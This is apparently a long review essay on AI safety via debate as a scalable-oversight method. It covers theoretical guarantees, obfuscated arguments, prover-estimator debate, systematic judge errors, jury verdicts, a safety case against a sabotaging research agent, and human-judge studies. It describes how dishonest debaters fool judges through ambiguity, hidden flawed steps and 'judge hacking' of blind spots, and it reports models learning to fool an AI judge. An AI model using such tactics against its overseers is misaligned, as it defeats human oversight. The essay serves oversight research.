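| Result | What it assumes of the judge | What it assumes of the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Carries out a fixed, polynomial-time check without mistakes | Unlimited computing power and perfect play |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, fixed answers | Answers every elementary step correctly, and could in principle check the whole argument | Time to write out the whole argument, and accurate predictions of the judge's answers |
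| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, varying answers | Varies only at random around the right rate, on questions where small shifts hardly affect the conclusion | The same |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Follows a fixed procedure without mistakes | Unlimited computing power |

The requirement that elementary steps be answered correctly is easy to overlook because the proofs build it into their definition of a right answer. In the 2023 model, the right answer is whatever follows from the oracle's answers to the small questions. If people reliably misjudge some of those questions, a perfectly played debate will reproduce the mistake. So under these theorems a judge only needs to be able to check one small step, but the theorems take the judge's values and factual beliefs as given.

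### OpenAI's trials with people

Real debaters also lack the abilities that the theorems assume. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates with people as both the debaters and the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

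In the early debates, debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, which the team planned to show to online workers. These workers tended to rush, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and asked new questions to take control of the conversation. The team concluded that better judges wouldn't be enough and that the rules had to change.

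The new rules resembled the prime-counting game. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with just one disputed claim. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would force water to spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the objection, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

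The team's answer was *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks whether "displacement" includes the air. Either answer exposes a false claim, and if the debater later contradicts the copy's answer, the honest side can show the judge both.

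In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP, where the evidence for an answer can be exponentially long. It suits AI systems because they are easy to copy. With human debaters, researchers could only imitate it, for example by returning to an earlier point in the debate when a debater gave an unexpected answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

One dishonest strategy survived all these changes. While playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes built a false argument on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong because its conclusion seemed to permit a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the faulty step.

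In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a general problem with debate. A dishonest debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing an error that neither the honest debater nor the judge can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano could build one for every physics question they studied.

An example from logic shows how the trick works. Alice must defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

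1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Bob knows that *F* is false, so he knows one of the claims is wrong, but he can't tell which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. Bob can only guess which one, and he will be right in about one debate in a thousand.

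In every other debate, the judge examines a true claim, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and rewards the liar, so the failure is not the judge's fault. Bob won the prime-counting game because he could see which half was false, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics problems in the same format, and each had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Bob also can't easily persuade the judge that Alice's argument is of a suspicious kind. An expert may sense this from having solved many similar problems, but that feeling is hard to defend step by step.

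Barnes and Christiano conclude that when computing power is limited, debate can be trusted on roughly those questions for which the debaters could write out and check a complete argument. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the judge may also use random choices. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no complete argument short enough to write out and check.

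The evidence comes from a small group working on physics puzzles. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the hidden flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically, that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, and that AI systems could be better at it. The trials therefore show that the strategy exists, but not how often trained debaters would discover it.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the obfuscation problem by making Alice write out every step, so an efficient honest debater who can check them all will find the false one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the full argument may be too long to write. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the complete argument has a million steps. A debate that expanded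 only the disputed step would need 2,000. But if the debaters are unsure about the unexpanded steps, Alice can again hide an error among them.

The same essay describes a test for bluffing. Suppose Alice's argument relies on knowing whether a huge number has a factor in a certain range. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same question about the product. If the copy pretends to know, Bob can prove it wrong. The test requires questions that Bob can answer but Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. The essay shows that for some problems, including certain puzzles from cryptography, such questions are too hard to produce.

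### Prover-estimator debate

A more successful approach gives the two debaters different jobs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, while Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
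2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking the answers to the earlier ones into account.
4. The protocol compares these probabilities with the one Bob gave for the larger claim. If they don't fit together, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the mismatch and loses if she got it wrong.
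5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges one elementary claim, and this verdict replaces the comparison in step 4.

If *p* is Bob's probability for the final claim, and *v* is 1 when the person finds it true and 0 when the person finds it false, Alice's reward for that round is

*a*(*v* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if she called Bob's probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

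Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among a thousand and neither debater knows which one it is. Bob gives the claim Alice picks a probability of 0.999. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also gains her nothing on average. Under the older rules, she would have won 999 of the 1,000 debates. Bob can also consistently say that each claim is probably true and that Alice's overall conclusion is false, just as each ticket in a lottery will probably lose although one will win.

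An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob, so the rewards grow at least fourfold with each round. If Bob gives a false probability early on, he must either contradict himself later or maintain the falsehood until a person judges the last claim. Alice's gain then outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is *stable*. They also prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

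An argument is stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than some small ε changes the conclusion's probability by less than a fixed fraction of ε. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true isn't stable. If Bob lowers each step's probability from 100% to 99%, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 37%. An argument whose conclusion needs only two of three independent pieces of evidence is stable, because the same change lowers the conclusion's probability only to 99.97%.

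The stability condition protects correct arguments from a Bob who doubts everything slightly. Without it, a correct argument that small doubts can overturn may lose, so the training fails to reward some true answers. False answers still gain nothing when the condition is missing, which is why the 2025 paper says that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

This changes when designers make an argument stable by adding evidence. The paper's method is to support each elementary judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten reports that all copy the same mistaken source would look like strong support for a false claim. Someone has to establish independence in another way, perhaps through a further debate, and safety then depends on doing so correctly.

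The proof also leaves a large gap between theory and practice. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater in a particular case. The guarantee also requires Bob to adapt fully to whatever strategy Alice adopts. The bound on his extra computation contains the factor *q* × 4^*q*, which is about ten million when *q*, the number of subclaims per round, is ten. The reward for honesty is small, and for questions of length *n*, training may take on the order of *n* debates before that reward has a noticeable effect.

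The protocol still can't use knowledge that Alice can't break down, because she has to know the answer to every subclaim. Barnes and Christiano worried about this case, in which an expert recognises the right answer from experience but can't derive it in small steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims and how to protect the protocol from systematic errors in the human verdicts that decide its last round.

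## The view that the judge's systematic errors are the real danger

The theorems behind debate assume that the judge decides small steps correctly or errs only at random, but neither is true of human judges. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accept this but have not given up on debate. They have done much to develop the view that debate can tolerate random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next, but not systematic errors, which the judge makes consistently on a certain kind of claim. A debater can learn what kind of claim that is and steer the debate towards it.

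A tired judge who misreads a sentence today may read it correctly tomorrow, but a judge who thinks a coin is due to land tails after five heads will make the same mistake again. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* also lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots as causes of systematic error.

### Ten bad claims in a thousand

Suppose an honest answer breaks down into 1,024 elementary claims, all true and all necessary. As in the prime-counting game, ten rounds of halving lead from the answer to a single claim. A dishonest opponent chooses which claim that is, and the judge rules on it. The judge would rule correctly on 99% of the claims.

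If the errors are random, every claim carries the same 1% risk, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing carefully among claims. The honest side wins 99% of the time. Three separate rulings on the final claim, with the majority deciding, would raise this to about 99.97%.

Now suppose the judge always misjudges the same ten or so claims, even when asked again, and always gets the rest right. An opponent who doesn't know which claims those are still loses 99% of the time, but one who does know can pick one of them and win every debate.

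The judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure, because it is 99% in both cases. The honest side needs the judge to be right about whichever claim a skilled opponent would choose, and a long argument gives the opponent many options. The table shows how accurate the judge would have to be if fixed errors were scattered independently among the claims.

| Claims judged correctly | Honest side wins, random errors | Average number of misjudged claims | Honest side wins, fixed errors known to the opponent |
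|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column is the chance that the answer contains no misjudged claim. Even a judge who errs on only one claim in ten thousand gives the opponent a way to win in about a tenth of debates.

A debater defending a false answer has even more freedom, because it can search through many possible arguments for one whose only false step is of a kind the judge reliably accepts. The honest opponent then points to that step, but the judge approves it anyway. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater can't find the false step.

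Random errors also do less harm in training than systematic ones. If a dishonest move succeeds only once in a hundred tries, a debater still gets far more reward for being honest. But if a move always works on a certain kind of claim, using it on such claims is rewarded every time.

The illustration is deliberately extreme. It assumes that the opponent knows all the judge's errors and that the answer fails if any one claim does. Real arguments often have some redundancy, and real debaters may find only a few of the judge's errors.

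### Debaters who find the weak spots

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, treats the supervision of AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose work it can't fully monitor. In the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) presented debate as a promising strategy but also sketched how it fails. When the judge makes systematic errors, the debaters can engage in judge hacking, which means winning by steering their arguments towards the judge's blind spots instead of by being right.

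Voudouris also spoke the following month at a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. According to its report, *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Voudouris found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit such errors. Debate could then be worse than a simpler check. In the example of the 1,024 claims, a judge who inspects one claim at random picks a misjudged one about once in a hundred times, while a knowledgeable liar in a debate leads the judge to one every time.

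Some evidence suggests that judges have weaknesses a debater could use. AI judges certainly do. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained against an AI judge learned to fool it, although adding a debate opponent reduced the problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four rhetorical tactics on 369 human judges recruited online.

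Each participant read one debate about a detective story with a known solution. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one debater used a tactic meant to exploit a particular bias: anchoring the reader on early information, arguing with logical fallacies, using needless jargon or writing at greater length. The tactic sometimes supported the true accusation and sometimes the false one, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

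Across all four tactics, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side using the tactic. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers.

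These results show that the judges were susceptible to the tactics, but they are weaker evidence about whether debate can correct for that. When Liu and colleagues added a tactic to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. And they told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment couldn't show whether models would discover those tactics in training.

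The tactics also worked for either side. If both debaters learn to use jargon, the effects may roughly cancel out, and training makes the debaters tiresome without teaching them to lie. A judge's weakness is more dangerous when only the side defending the false answer can exploit it, for example when the judge reliably accepts one kind of invalid inference.

Judges were also right more often when the true accusation came first (63%) than when it came second (41%). A designer could randomise the speaking order, which would turn this systematic error into a random one that neither debater could exploit. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so part of the gap may come from differences between the stories.

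### Irving's model of human error

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then at AISI, proposed a way to make debate safe even when nobody knows where the judge's errors are. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, represents the human judge as a function

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*.

Here *X* is the set of questions a person might have to answer, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* means that *H* returns a probability for each answer, because people vary. Debate is a shortcut through an enormous computation that consults *H* many times. The usual theory assumes that the full computation would reach a safe answer if it could be run. Irving points out that this is a strong assumption. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, the computation has to avoid their mistakes by asking other questions.

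Irving therefore starts from a computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, and adds an assumption that the errors are rare:

*H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

A distribution here means how often each question comes up. If ε is 0.01, people may be wrong about one question in a hundred, and the designers don't need to know which one. Irving expects other methods to handle errors when the designers already know which questions people get wrong.

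The main proposal gives Bob, who tries to refute Alice's claims, a limited power to overrule the judge:

1. Bob marks a set of questions on which he rejects the judge's answers.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
3. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, measured by μ.

An honest Bob can mark exactly the questions people get wrong and supply the right answers. A false claim then loses, as it would before a judge who made no mistakes. But a dishonest Bob can use the same ability against a true claim. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

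The honest answer with 1,024 claims fails this test. If μ gives each claim equal weight and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule ten claims, and overruling one is enough to defeat the answer. Suppose instead that the claims form 16 separate lines of argument with 64 claims each, and that any one line is enough to establish the answer. Bob can defeat ten lines by overruling one claim in each, but six remain, so Alice wins. The rule protects against false answers, but it also rejects true ones that depend on too few judgements. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate involves a similar tradeoff.

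The strength of the assumption that errors are rare depends on the choice of μ. It could describe the questions people normally meet or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, and Irving warns that these may be very different. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters learn to ask only questions from that 1%. The judge would then be wrong in every debate, even though the assumption holds for ordinary questions.

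Designers can avoid this by measuring errors on the questions the debaters actually bring, which they can observe. But they must then assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly, and judge hacking would make that assumption false. Irving acknowledges that the limit on errors is an assumption either way.

Bob's list of marked questions could also be far too long to write down. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, as soon as the question is known. Cliff can say whether Bob rejects the judge's answer to any smaller question, and the system resets him after each query so that he can't adapt to the course of the debate. Before the debate starts, the protocol tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many of the judge's answers.

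Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving suggests building up Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. The guarantee may also weaken for debaters with limited computing power, since they could mark only sets of questions that have a reasonably short description. Irving suspects that some useful result would still hold under this limit.

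In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's judgements. Irving suggested two ways. Larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against, provided the designers know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, the designers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets the safety margin by how large ε can be while the system still makes progress, instead of by how often people are wrong.

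Wei Dai also objected that Bob's rejections could keep true answers from winning. Suppose the debate is about whether a certain computer program ever stops running, and the judge can normally answer any such question. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so if Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the topic, he can overrule every relevant answer without exceeding his limit. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge's help. Irving's reply addressed ε but not this example. The objection applies to the version with Cliff, because Bob sees the question first.

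Roger Dearnaley objected that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or facing a hard task, and these may be mostly random, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. Dearnaley suggested that AI systems study these patterns as part of learning human values. As Dearnaley recognised, this requires an AI system that is already aligned enough to want to do the research well, so reliability would depend somewhat less on the judge and more on the AI.

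### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 mathematical treatment of collective verdicts. Suppose each of three jurors is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven such jurors, the majority is right 71.0% of the time.

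The gain depends on the jurors erring independently. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, notes that the standard theory assumes this. If all the jurors make the same errors, a jury is no better than a single judge. On claims that mislead most people, a jury does worse than a single judge, as the last column of this table shows.

| Jurors | Each right 60%, independently | Each right 60%, identical errors | Each right 40%, otherwise independently |
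|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 60% | 29.0% |

In the last column, all jurors share a bias towards the wrong answer, and only their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote removes the independent errors but leaves the bias, so the jury is more reliably wrong than one person. Voudouris warns that juries can amplify shared errors in this way.

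Adding jurors can therefore raise average accuracy and still make the judgment easier to exploit. Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of claims, but only 40% of the time on the remaining tenth, where they share a bias. On claims chosen at random, a single juror is right 76% of the time and a jury of seven about 90%. But a dishonest debater who always steers towards the biased tenth wins 60% of debates before one juror and 71% before the jury. A researcher who checked only average accuracy would wrongly conclude that the jury had made debate safer.

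When blind spots differ from person to person, even a small jury helps a great deal. If each juror always misjudges their own independently scattered set of about ten of the 1,024 claims, the opponent has to find a claim that a majority of the jurors misjudge. No such claim exists in about 74% of cases with three jurors, and in more than 99.9% with seven. Although no individual juror has improved, the honest side is almost certain to win with seven jurors, whereas it was almost certain to lose with a single judge.

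It is difficult to find people or models whose errors differ this much. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of AI judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Three judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% if they had made their mistakes independently. Choosing jurors for their differences would help, but designers would need to know where each juror goes wrong, and they don't know that on questions nobody can check.

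### Good human input as a premise

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for thinking that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the AI research agent mentioned earlier, which might sabotage its company's research by producing false results. The agent learns honesty through debate, and their case rests on four claims:

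1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies being mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The judge matters most for the second claim. The case needs several premises. One of them, which UK AISI calls "good human input", is that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

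| Premise | What it is meant to rule out | State of the argument in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good human input | Judges who reliably reward some wrong answers | Expected to be among the hardest parts |
| Exploration guarantees | Debaters avoiding winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them | No robust method |
| No obfuscated arguments | False arguments whose flaw nobody can find | Prover-estimator debate, which needs stable arguments |
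| Continued training during use | An agent that turns dishonest once training ends | Straightforward in principle if set up correctly |
| Low stakes | A few errors causing a disaster | An isolated data centre, reset after each task |

Showing that the human input is good requires separate evidence about the people and about the model that imitates them. AISI suggests testing the people with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. But judges who do well in mathematics may do badly in fields where nobody can check the answer. Researchers could look for familiar biases in those fields, but they might miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either. The main worry about the model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

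Exploration guarantees make good human input more important. They are evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, which helps when the judge rewards the right things. But if the judge has a blind spot, a debater that has explored every profitable strategy has also found how to exploit it. AISI notes that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better results when the reward is bad.

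The final safeguard also protects much better against random error than against systematic error. Before anyone uses a research paper from the agent, a checking version of the model debates it several times, and the paper must pass every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate through random error, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because the judge reliably misjudges that kind of claim, it will pass all three. AISI recognises that a saboteur would need a false paper that escapes detection this reliably, and argues that this would be hard. It still assumes the worst case, treating every remaining error as the work of a perfectly competent schemer.

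The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements and covers only AI research and development. AISI expects moral and emotional bias to be less common there, but doesn't expect the same of errors of reasoning. It is tentatively optimistic that better tools and a suitable number and mix of people can improve the judging. It also suggests letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to misjudge.

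A year later, three of the sketch's four authors helped write a more pessimistic paper. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage it. If the paper is right, restricting debate to AI research removes less of the problem than the sketch suggested.

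The post accompanying the paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate may not work for these tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. The same problem makes it difficult to make an argument stable by adding evidence.

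## How accurately people judge debates about a text they cannot read

Four studies published between 2022 and 2024 tested human judges on debates about a long story. The debaters could read all of it, while the judges saw it only briefly or not at all. Reading a debate didn't make judges more accurate in the first two studies, but it made them much more accurate in the later two.

### The stories and the quotations

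All four studies took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test how well AI models understand long texts. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Three or five people then answered each question after reading the text at leisure, and five others answered it with only 45 seconds to skim or search the text. The questions that most of the hurried group got wrong form the "hard" half of the dataset. When a new group read the texts at leisure, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions, so even full access to the text doesn't guarantee a perfect score.

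The debate studies keep two of the four answers, the right one and a wrong one that readers found tempting.

The judge can trust the debaters' quotations, but a genuine quotation may not settle the question. In one story, people are trapped on an alien ship, and the question asks what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both debaters quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The debater defending the wrong answer said that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No single quotation can prove that claim, but a quotation that mentions bounty hunters would refute it. If the judge knows that the opponent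 has read the story, the opponent's failure to produce such a quotation is some evidence that the claim is true.

### Two studies in which the arguments didn't help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate without rebuttals. A different writer argued for each answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Each judge alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

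Judges given only the story were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges needed to see each side answer the other. The researchers hired professional writers to rebut the original arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 after a trial, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. After both rounds, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the quotations,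 a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges in each condition declined to answer 7–8% of the time.

Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and both sides averaged above seven out of ten. About 90% of the sampled rebuttals for the right answer clearly addressed the opposing argument.

### Human debaters and practised judges

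Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants, mostly undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

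The researchers ranked judges by the score

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who ends up 99% sure of the wrong answer scores below −6.6. The rule rewards honest probabilities and makes confident mistakes very costly.

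Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using human debaters and consultants in some sessions and OpenAI's GPT-4 in others.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
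| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Debate between people was the only condition in which the average judge did better than they would have by answering 50% and stopping immediately. In the other three conditions, judges were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost more through long sessions and overconfident mistakes than they gained.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When a judge asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, the consultant could say that the story contained none. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had not obtained the decisive evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to present that evidence.

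GPT-4 was much less persuasive than people when arguing for the wrong answer. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. It also debated poorly. Debates between copies of GPT-4 contained about a third as much newly quoted text per round as debates between people, and 35% of the text the model quoted had already been quoted. These weaknesses help explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4.

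The ten-point advantage of human debate is uncertain. It is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). Michael and colleagues also added consultancy in June, after participants had practised debate for months, so some of the gap may come from their experience with debate.

About 25 of the human debates ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of these, the honest debater did not present important evidence, and in 33% the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Both problems seem fixable. Overconfidence is more worrying, because judges who were at least 95% sure were wrong 12% of the time. Bowman, who worked on the study, said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6–7% of questions even after months of effort, and saw no easy way to lower that rate.

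### AI debaters and paid judges

Khan and colleagues repeated the test with better AI debaters. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Software marked every quotation as verified or unverified.

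The researchers trained 30 paid workers for a week on easier questions, with feedback, then kept 21 who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They did not choose judges by their accuracy on the hard questions, because real supervisors wouldn't have an answer key. In the main test, they collected 953 judgements on 47 questions.

Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, because a person who has already judged a question can't judge it again without being influenced by the first attempt. The 28-point gain from debate is therefore approximate. But accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in every batch of debates with GPT-4 models, so differences between batches are unlikely to explain a gain that large.

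These judges tended to be underconfident. Khan and colleagues found that judges who read completed debate transcripts were at least 75% sure of their verdict on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those. A training scheme could discard the less confident verdicts, but some of the rest would still be wrong.

Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98.6% of the time. The observed accuracy is close to that, which suggests that most mistakes in this study were random. However, each judge read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts also reduced the effect of debates in which the honest debater happened to choose poor quotations. The debaters also had not been trained against these judges,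 so they had not searched systematically for mistakes the judges share.

### More persuasive debaters

If debate works, judges should become more accurate as both debaters become more persuasive, because skill should help the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues tested this by creating 20 debaters of varying strength from several models. In a tournament, each pair argued both sides of every question, and the researchers rated the debaters by their wins, as in chess. A debater's rating therefore measured how persuasive it was, whether or not it was defending the truth.

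The tournament used AI judges because people would have been too slow and expensive. Higher-rated debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the advantage of having the right answer grew with the rating. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

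Khan and colleagues have less evidence on human judges. In one extra experiment, people judged debates between two lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, less accurately than any batch with GPT-4 models, which fits the trend. But accuracy was about the same with both debaters, although the AI judges had rated the Claude 2.1 debater much higher, so people and AI judges may not find the same things persuasive. The results of Michael and colleagues also fit the trend, since replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%.

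How far the trend continues is unknown. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is milder optimisation than training on thousands of verdicts. The models had also been trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make this rarer, but any remaining reluctance to lie would make debate look better than it is. All these results come from people or from models released by early 2024, and current models could be much better at both deceiving a judge and exposing deception.

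### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Judges | What they saw of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | 90 seconds' access, plus quotations | 68–72% | 72–74% with the same access and quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Up to five minutes' access, plus quotations | 72% | 75% with the same access and quotations |
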